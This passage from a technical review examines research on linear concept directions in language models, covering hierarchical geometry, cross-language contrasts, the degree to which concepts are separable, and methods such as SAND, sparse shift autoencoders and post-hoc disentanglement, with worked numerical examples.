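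In a reply, Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines but objected that the plot of joy and sadness didn't use an estimated vector for joy. The cosine between the two vectors was 0.22 when both were estimated. The cosine between sadness and the difference between sadness and joy was 0.68, far from a right angle. The theory doesn't predict a right angle there, since joy is not a kind of sadness.

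Park and colleagues then added three baselines to their paper. In one, they replaced the true parent with a random category, and the cosine moved far from 0. Lee and colleagues point out that a random category almost guarantees this result. If the child's vector c is at right angles to a random vector r, then (c − r) · r = −|r|². If c and r are also equally long, the cosine between c − r and r is −0.71, whatever the categories mean.

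The next baseline shuffled the vectors among the words, and the right angles remained. Park and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between the word lists. Suppose a child category contains "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and its parent also contains "France", "scientist" and "diamond". If the six word vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the average vectors of child and parent have a dot product of 3/18, or 1/6. The parent average's dot product with itself is 6/36, also 1/6. The vector from the parent average to the child average is therefore exactly at right angles to the parent average, even though the categories are meaningless.

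For the last baseline, they estimated each category from a separate random 70% of its words, so that the child's words were no longer all in the parent's list. The cosine then moved to around −0.2 for the shuffled vectors but stayed close to 0 for the real ones. This difference is the best evidence that the right angles reflect meaning.

However, it may add little to the earlier finding that words in a category have something in common. If they do, the choice of which 70% to use matters less. Also, if every word in a parent category belongs to exactly one child category, the parent's average vector is the weighted mean of the children's average vectors. The differences between the children's averages and the parent's then have a weighted mean of zero, and so do their dot products with the parent's average, whatever the vectors are. Park and colleagues used a more complicated estimate than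 the average, but they describe the two as similar.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer a simpler explanation for the pattern. They assume only that words closer together in WordNet's hierarchy appear near each other more often. In their fit, a measure of this tendency falls to about 29% of its previous value with each step through the hierarchy. Vectors calculated from this rule first separate broad groups, such as plants and animals, and then finer ones, such as birds and fish. A parent's vector is also nearly perpendicular to the difference between its child's vector and its own. Gemma-2B's vectors show the same pattern.

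Park and colleagues expect this geometry because, they argue, the model learns to change "animal" without changing the contrast between "mammal" and "bird". If Nava and Wyart are right, the geometry contains information about the hierarchy, but it could arise without the model having learned to do this.

These results all concern the last layer and single-token words. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied middle layers and longer names, such as "Babe Ruth", in five domains. They learned a separate linear map from child to parent for each domain and level of the hierarchy. In Llama 3.1 8B, the maps identified the right parent 52–93% of the time, depending on the domain. Editing the child's vector made the model prefer a chosen new parent in 35–67% of cases.

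The information lay in different parts of the space for different domains, so no single direction represented "is a kind of" or "is part of". The maps for different levels could also contradict each other. One map correctly placed dolphins among the cetaceans (whales and their relatives), but the map for the next level placed them among the fish.

### Eight languages in three models

Languages cannot be varied independently for two reasons: they are alternatives to one another, and they belong to families. Marinov and colleagues studied four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance ones (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese), which give 28 contrasts, such as English to French. They added three concepts unrelated to language, including male to female, and tested Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The word pairs came from a bilingual dictionary for English,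 German, French and Spanish, and from Google Translate for the other languages.

When the 2023 test that leaves out one pair at a time was repeated, the male-to-female pairs in Qwen3-4B were clearly distinguishable from random pairs, and most language contrasts were partially distinguishable. The result for Dutch to Swedish was weaker but still better than chance. These are judgments from histograms, with few numbers to support them.

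Marinov and colleagues attribute the weaker results to languages being closely related or rare in the training text. The word pairs may also contribute, because translating single words without context is error-prone, and some words, such as "hand" and "arm", are spelled the same in Dutch and Swedish and so give no difference vector.

Most pairs of contrasts that share no language were nearly at right angles, and Marinov and colleagues conclude that the languages are largely separable. By the four-word test, however, none of the 28 contrasts is separable from any other. Varying English to French independently of German to Spanish would require a word that is both English and German.

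The right angles can still occur if the eight languages form a simplex, with every pair equally far apart. Two contrasts that start from the same language then have a cosine of 0.5, while two with no language in common have a cosine of 0. Steering from English to French would therefore leave the odds of German against Spanish unchanged. This is a useful form of independence, even though a word can belong to only one of these languages at a time.

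The exceptions follow the similarities between languages. For example, the direction from Italian to Portuguese partly separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, although it was defined with words from neither language, while the direction from male to female did not separate them. Directions involving German overlapped with capitalisation, as Park and colleagues had found in LLaMA-2.

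Within each family, the languages formed a shape like a simplex, roughly at right angles to the vector for the family. The shape alone is weak evidence, because random categories form simplices too. But more similar languages were also closer together, which random categories would not explain.

The shifts in log-odds from steering varied between language pairs. Steering gave only limited control over the models' text, and this control depended heavily on the context and on how words split into tokens. Control may be limited because the directions come only from single-token words, while much text in languages such as Dutch consists of word pieces.

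Marinov and colleagues suggest that a safety filter developed in English may work partly in Spanish and less well in more distant languages. They didn't test any filters, and all eight languages in their study are Indo-European and use the Latin alphabet.

### Are natural concepts ever cleanly separable?

Grammar and spelling provide the best candidates for concepts that can be varied independently. The change from "cat" to "cats" is much the same as the change from "car" to "cars", even though cats are alive and cars are not. Almost any English word can be capitalised, because almost any word can start a sentence. These concepts follow rules that mostly don't depend on meaning, which may be why inflections did so well in Fournier and colleagues' comparison with shuffled pairs.

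Even these concepts have exceptions. "Scissors" has no ordinary singular, and "glasses" can mean spectacles. A capital letter turns "polish" into a nationality and "march" into a month.

The case against clean separation is stronger for concepts that describe or evaluate things. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, studied 32 scales, such as beautiful to ugly and soft to hard, in the middle layers of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B. They used ten pairs of opposites to define a direction for each scale and compared the directions with a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated 360 words.

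The three main dimensions accounted for more than 45% of the variation in the 32 directions in the smaller model and more than 33% in the larger one. If the directions were at right angles and equally long, any three dimensions could account for at most 9.4%. Two directions also tended to overlap more when people's ratings on the corresponding scales were more strongly correlated.

These overlaps affected what the models wrote. Kozlowski and Boutyline asked whether the models associated a word such as "piano" more with "soft" or "hard", and added the direction for another scale to the model's internal vectors for that word. Shifting "piano" toward "beautiful" also tended to make the models associate it more with "soft". The more two directions overlapped, the larger this side effect was. Both the side effects and the intended effects were smaller in the 70B model.

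Beauty and softness are still separable by the four-word test, since an old cushion can be soft and ugly. Softness may be a confound in the direction for beauty, or it may be part of what people mean by "beautiful", much as people disagree about whether class is part of race. The match with human ratings suggests that the overlap comes from how people use these words rather than from a poor choice of pairs. Subtracting softness from the direction for beauty might leave a direction that no longer represents beauty as people understand it.

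Separability is therefore better treated as a matter of degree. The average cosine between difference vectors is a rough measure. If there are many pairs and their difference vectors are equally long, this average is the share of each vector's squared length that all the pairs have in common. For the inflections that Fournier and colleagues studied in older word vectors, the average cosine was about 0.3, so roughly 30% of the squared length was common to the pairs and the rest was interaction or noise. Measuring the same combination in many contexts could help to separate interaction from noise, because only the noise would average out.

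The degree also depends on the words. The following examples are based on how English and German work, not on measurements in a model.

| Concepts | Words for which they separate well | Words for which they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Number and kind of thing | cat, car, house | scissors, water |
| Capitalisation and language, for English and German | verbs | nouns |
| Size and kind of thing | mouse, chair, house | mistake, brother |
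| Real or fake, and kind of thing | flower, tree | gun, name |

Anyone who claims that two concepts are separable should specify which words the claim covers. Someone who finds a direction for size using words for animals and furniture has some reason to expect it to work for buildings, but should test it again before applying it to abstract things such as mistakes.

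## Estimating directions without pairs that differ in one concept

Truthfulness has no list of matched word pairs, and a direction for size estimated from words for animals and furniture may not apply to the size of a mistake. Several research groups have therefore stopped requiring pairs that differ in only one concept. They accept data in which other concepts also vary, and make an assumption about that variation, for example that it cancels out on average or that no two concepts always change together.

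### Adding up normalised differences

Trung Nguyen and Yan Leng object that a pair such as king/queen fits several concepts. In *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, they propose a method called SAND, which uses pairs of prompts, such as a question with a true answer and the same question with a false one. SAND takes the difference between the model's internal vectors for the two prompts in each pair, rescales each difference to length 1, and adds up the results.

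Nguyen and Leng justify summing the rescaled differences by assuming that they follow a von Mises-Fisher distribution, which is similar to a bell curve but describes directions. The probability density of a direction x is proportional to exp(κ μ · x), where μ is the mean direction and κ measures how tightly the directions cluster around it. For k pairs, the logarithm of the joint density is κ μ · (x₁ + … + xₖ) plus a term that doesn't depend on μ. This is largest when μ points the same way as the sum, so the sum gives the most likely mean direction.

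Rescaling each difference vector to unit length prevents one long vector from dominating the average. Suppose the target direction is (0, 1) and three pairs give the difference vectors (6, 8), (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). Their plain average has a cosine of 0.88 with the target. After rescaling, the first and third vectors become (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8), so their first coordinates cancel and the cosine is 1.

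Rescaling changes the lengths of the difference vectors but not their directions, so a confound shared by all the pairs remains, as it does with plain averaging. The distribution's mean direction may therefore differ from the direction of the intended concept.

The truthfulness experiment may have such a confound. It used six questions from the instructions for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and LLaMA-2-Chat-13B wrote the false answers. The true and false answers could therefore differ in style as well as in truth. The direction still helped three LLaMA-2 chat models identify true answers in TruthfulQA, with accuracies of 56% to 71%, so it probably represents more than style.

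These accuracies were 1.3 to 2 points higher than with principal component analysis. The accuracy tables don't include plain averaging, but it produced directions very similar to SAND's, so the gain may have little to do with rescaling.

Nguyen and Leng also repeated the "king", "queen" and "King" steering test. SAND moved the odds in the intended directions, while the gender and capitalisation vectors from principal component analysis moved them the wrong way. Those reversals may only reflect an arbitrary choice of sign, because principal component analysis finds an axis without determining which end is female. The experiment used Park and colleagues' word pairs, so it doesn't show how well SAND works with messier pairs.

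Sood (2025), in *One Concept at a Time*, explicitly states a similar assumption, that across many pairs the main systematic change is the concept and incidental changes average out. He proposes several checks, including whether two halves of the data give similar directions and whether a pair's position along the direction correlates with its change in length or sentiment. If the checks fail badly, the researcher should conclude that the model has no clean direction for the concept.

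The correlation check can miss the worst confounds, because a difference that is the same in every pair can't correlate with anything. For example, if every respectful message is exactly five words longer than its disrespectful counterpart, the confound would only show up when comparing the average lengths of the two groups.

### Pairs that differ in several unknown concepts

In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) allow each pair to differ in several concepts and don't require anyone to know which ones. They assume the internal vector is a linear function of the concepts, so the difference between a pair's vectors is a weighted sum of the directions of the concepts that changed.

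The method has three steps.

1. Collect the difference vectors of many pairs.
2. Train one linear map to turn each difference vector into a list of concept changes, and another to turn the list back into the difference vector.
3. Limit the average number of changes in the lists, so that the maps have to explain each pair with few concepts.

The second map contains one steering vector for each entry in the list. The entries have no names, so someone has to try each vector and see what it changes.

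The guarantee depends mainly on which concepts change together. Let V be the set of concepts that change in at least some pairs, and S the set that changes in a particular kind of pair. For every concept k in V, the sets S that leave out k must together cover all the other concepts:

⋃ S = V \ {k}, where the union is over all S that do not contain k.

In other words, for any two concepts, some pairs must change the one without the other, and some must do the reverse.

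Suppose the three concepts are gender, language and number (singular to plural). Some pairs change gender and language (king/reine), some change gender and number (king/queens), and some change language and number (king/rois). The condition holds even though every pair changes two concepts. For example, the pairs that leave gender fixed change both language and number. The condition would fail if language never changed without gender, even if gender sometimes changed alone.

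Let g, l and n be the true directions. A mixed set such as g + l, l and n can also express every difference vector, so perfect reconstruction can't distinguish the two sets, but sparsity can. For example, if a pair's difference vector is g + 3n, the true set needs two terms, while the mixed set needs three: (g + l) − l + 3n. The following table counts the terms for each kind of pair.

| Concepts that change | True directions | Mixed set, if the amounts of change vary | Mixed set, if every change has size 1 |
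|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and language | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Gender and number | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Language and number | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 2 | 2.33 | 2 |

If the amounts of change vary, the true directions need the fewest terms. If every change has size 1, the mixed set needs the same number of terms overall, because it represents a pair that changes gender and language with the single term g + l. It needs fewer if such pairs are more common than pairs that change gender and number. Joshi and colleagues therefore also require the amounts to vary continuously, which excludes strictly binary concepts. Park and colleagues' definition allows the length of a gender step to vary from pair to pair, which could help, but it doesn't guarantee enough variation.

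With only two concepts, the condition still requires pairs that change just one. If the concepts are gender and language, a pair that leaves gender fixed can only change language. The method doesn't need such pairs to be labeled, but it still needs them to exist. It can do without them only when there are three or more concepts.

The experiments mostly test these easier cases. The data set that varies gender and language has equal numbers of pairs that change only gender, only language, or both, so two thirds differ in only one concept. The word data sets contain only about 100 to 200 examples. The table shows how strongly the learned features correlated with the true concept labels in Gemma-2-2B, where 1 is perfect.

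| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Existing sparse autoencoder | Linear probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Gender and language | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| English to French and English to German | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Refusing requests | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Gender and profession in biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The new method did best on the word lists, but labelled probes did much better on refusal and biographies. The new method's large lead over the existing autoencoder on French and German nearly disappeared in the smaller Pythia-70M (0.71 against 0.70). The English-to-French direction learned from words for occupations transferred to words for household objects, which suggests that it wasn't specific to one topic.

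Joshi and colleagues also used a gender vector to steer Gemma's continuation of "The CEO of the tech startup announced". At a strength of 1, all three printed continuations refer to the CEO as a woman who resigns or retires. None of the three unsteered continuations mentions the CEO leaving. The vector may include something besides gender, or the wording may explain the departures, since "resignation" is a natural word after "announced her", and probably after "announced his" too. Steering towards male would help distinguish these explanations.

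Joshi and colleagues suggest that researchers could also pair texts at random, which would take almost no effort. But two random sentences differ in many concepts, and the proof holds only if the number of varying concepts is no greater than the number of dimensions in the model's vectors. The proof also requires each concept to have the same direction in every context, and "fake" has no single direction to recover if it changes "gun" and "name" in different ways.

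### Sets of examples instead of pairs

Collecting texts about nurses is easier than rewriting each one to be about an engineer. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) prove that it can be enough to have sets of examples in which one or more concepts have roughly a chosen value. They treat a concept as a linear function of hidden variables behind the data, and show that such sets can be enough to recover it.

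Averages of such sets would mix correlated concepts, but the ratio of probabilities between a selected set and the general population would not. Suppose the general population consists of the 100 nurses (90 women) and 100 engineers (90 men) from the earlier example, and we select only the nurses.

| Person | Share of the general set | Share of the nurse set | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 45% | 90% | 2 |
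| Male nurse | 5% | 10% | 2 |
| Female engineer | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Male engineer | 45% | 0% | 0 |

The ratio depends on occupation but not on gender, although 90% of the selected people are women. In general, if z is the vector of hidden variables, p(z) its usual density, a the direction of the concept and b the chosen value, then the selected set has the density

p_selected(z) ∝ p(z) q(a · z − b),

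where the function q describes how strictly the selection enforces the value. Dividing by p(z) cancels all the usual correlations and leaves only the concept.

This works only if the selection depends on nothing else. That assumption replaces the assumption that the words in a pair differ in only one concept. If the texts about nurses came from a source where 95% of nurses are women, the ratios would be 2.1 for female nurses and 1 for male nurses, and gender would reappear in the result.

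The sets also have to be diverse, meaning that for any two concepts, some set selects for one but not the other. If this and the other conditions hold, n + 2 sets can be enough for n concepts. Joshi and colleagues describe the result as recovering each concept's subspace up to a linear transformation. This leaves only the scale and sign of a one-dimensional concept undetermined, but it doesn't identify separate axes for a concept with several dimensions, such as colour.

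The paper uses synthetic data, where the true concepts are known, and also tests steering towards truthful answers on TruthfulQA. A later version, *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning*, adds experiments with CLIP. The synthetic tests support the proof more directly, because nobody knows the complete set of true concepts behind ordinary text.

### Starting from what the model does

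*Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) looks for concepts that explain differences in a model's behaviour. In its main example, a model reads a biography and judges whether the person earns a six-figure salary. The model usually answers yes for lawyers and no for painters, but its answer depends on gender for people in medium-pay occupations. This gives four classes of behaviour: high pay, medium pay and male, medium pay and female, and low pay.

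A concept is "causally differentiating" for two classes if changing it is necessary and, for some examples, sufficient to move from one class to the other. Gender differentiates the two classes with medium pay, and occupation differentiates high pay from low pay. The central assumption is that every relevant concept is the only differentiating concept for at least one pair of classes.

The method then works as follows.

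1. Group the inputs by the model's response, for example by its probability of answering yes.
2. Train a small network to compress the model's internal vector into a few numbers that predict the group.
3. For each two groups, look for examples that differ in only one of these numbers, and train the network to bring such examples closer to an exact match.
4. Require the changes between groups to cover all the numbers.

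The second step alone recovers the concepts only up to a linear mixture. Goyal and colleagues prove that, if the assumptions hold, the third step removes the mixing and leaves only the order and scale of the concepts undetermined.

They tested this on 20,000 real biographies, but simulated the yes-or-no behaviour so that it depended only on gender and pay. With internal vectors from Llama-3.1-8B, the method scored 0.86 for disentanglement, where 1 means each learned number reflects a single concept. Without the third step, it scored 0.05. Existing sparse autoencoders reached at most 0.76, even when the researchers used the true labels to select the best feature for each concept.

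Training uses no labels for gender or pay, but Goyal and colleagues chose the network's settings using a disentanglement score on validation data, which requires such labels. They then reused these settings in a case study of refusal, where the true concepts are unknown. They grouped harmful, harmless and seemingly harmful prompts by how likely Llama was to refuse them, and interpreted the two learned numbers as harmfulness and topic. The three kinds of prompt separated clearly, but the interpretation comes from looking at a plot.

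Some simple behaviours violate the assumption. Suppose a model answers yes only for men in highly paid jobs. Changing gender is enough to get a yes for a female lawyer, and changing occupation is enough for a male painter, so neither change is necessary in every case. Gender and occupation can still vary freely, but the method is not guaranteed to find them. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is hard to verify in practice.

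The learned numbers are also not concept directions as Park and colleagues define them. The small network can be nonlinear, so changing one of its outputs may not correspond to adding one vector to the model's internal state. Goyal and colleagues leave steering to future work.

### Separating correlated directions afterwards

Another approach is to start with directions that mix concepts and try to correct them. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, study networks that classify images. They first estimate a vector for each concept from labelled images with and without it. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes, the vectors for "necktie" and "moustache" overlap because both are common in pictures of men.

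They optimise all the vectors together and add a penalty for not being at right angles:

L = L_concepts + α ‖CCᵀ − I‖².

The rows of C are the concept vectors, so CCᵀ contains their pairwise dot products. I is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when every vector has length 1 and all are at right angles to each other. α sets the weight of the penalty relative to fitting the labels.

The vectors became almost perfectly orthogonal in both CelebA and FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird images in which each type of beak came with a particular tail 70% of the time. On average, they still separated images with and without each concept nearly as well as before, though "pale skin" improved most and "young" got worse. A very large α made the vectors orthogonal but much less accurate.

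In example images, adding the original necktie vector also added a moustache or glasses, while the adjusted vector mostly added the necktie. In a more controlled test, 40% of photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others had a timestamp added, so that a network would use it as a shortcut. A white box often appeared with the timestamp. Removing the original timestamp vector reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs, but removing the adjusted vector worked well on photographs with and without timestamps.

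Perpendicular vectors don't always separate the concepts, though. Let the true directions be (1, 0) for neckties and (0, 1) for moustaches. If correlation turns the estimates into (1, 0.4) and (0.4, 1), the nearest pair of perpendicular unit vectors is the true pair. But moustaches are rarer than neckties, so the errors may be unequal. If the estimates are (1, 0.1) and (0.5, 1), the nearest such pair is about (0.98, −0.20) and (0.20, 0.98). Adding the original necktie estimate raises the moustache coordinate by 0.1, while adding the adjusted vector lowers it by about 0.20.

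The true directions may also not be at right angles, as with beauty and softness. Since the method already requires labels for every concept, it would be useful to compare it with a regression that predicts the internal vector from all the labels at once. The regression could correct for correlations between labelled concepts without requiring right angles, as long as the concepts' effects are additive. Erogullari and colleagues compare their vectors only with vectors estimated separately for each concept.

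### Where separability comes back in

| Method | Data needed | Assumption in place of the single-concept pair | Guarantee | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAND | Pairs labelled with the intended change | Other differences cancel on average | Most likely mean direction, including any shared confound | Truthfulness tests and word steering in LLaMA-2 |
| Sparse shift autoencoder | Unlabelled pairs with several changes | No concept changes only when another does; amounts vary; effects add up | Individual directions, except for order and scale | Word lists and some real texts |
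| Conditional sets | Sets selected by concept | Selection depends only on the chosen concepts, and the sets are diverse | Concept subspaces, up to linear transformation | Synthetic data, CLIP and language models |
| Causal differentiating concepts | Inputs grouped by behaviour | Each concept alone separates some two groups | Concepts, except for order and scale | Biographies with simulated behaviour |
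| Separation afterwards | Labels for every concept | Concept directions are at right angles | None | Faces and artificial birds |

Most of these methods still need something close to separability. SAND needs the other concepts to change independently of the target often enough to cancel out. Goyal and colleagues' definition involves changing one hidden concept while keeping the rest fixed, which is the original requirement applied to a model's behaviour. Erogullari and colleagues push the directions for every pair of attributes towards right angles, even those for "black hair" and "blond hair", which are alternatives.

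The sparse shift autoencoder relaxes the requirement the most, because it doesn't need all four combinations of two concepts. For "animal" and "mammal", the words "oak", "trout" and "dog" are enough, even though the fourth combination, a mammal that isn't an animal, doesn't exist. Going from "oak" to "trout" changes only "animal", and going from "trout" to "dog" changes only "mammal". English, French and German also lack a fourth combination, and the autoencoder separated the two language contrasts well in Gemma.

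The method instead requires the concepts' effects to add up in the same way everywhere and the amounts of change to vary. Being a mammal is all or nothing, so the proof may not cover that concept. Pairs that differ in one concept are still useful for checking the result. Joshi and colleagues measured the accuracy of their steering vectors on held-out pairs of this kind.
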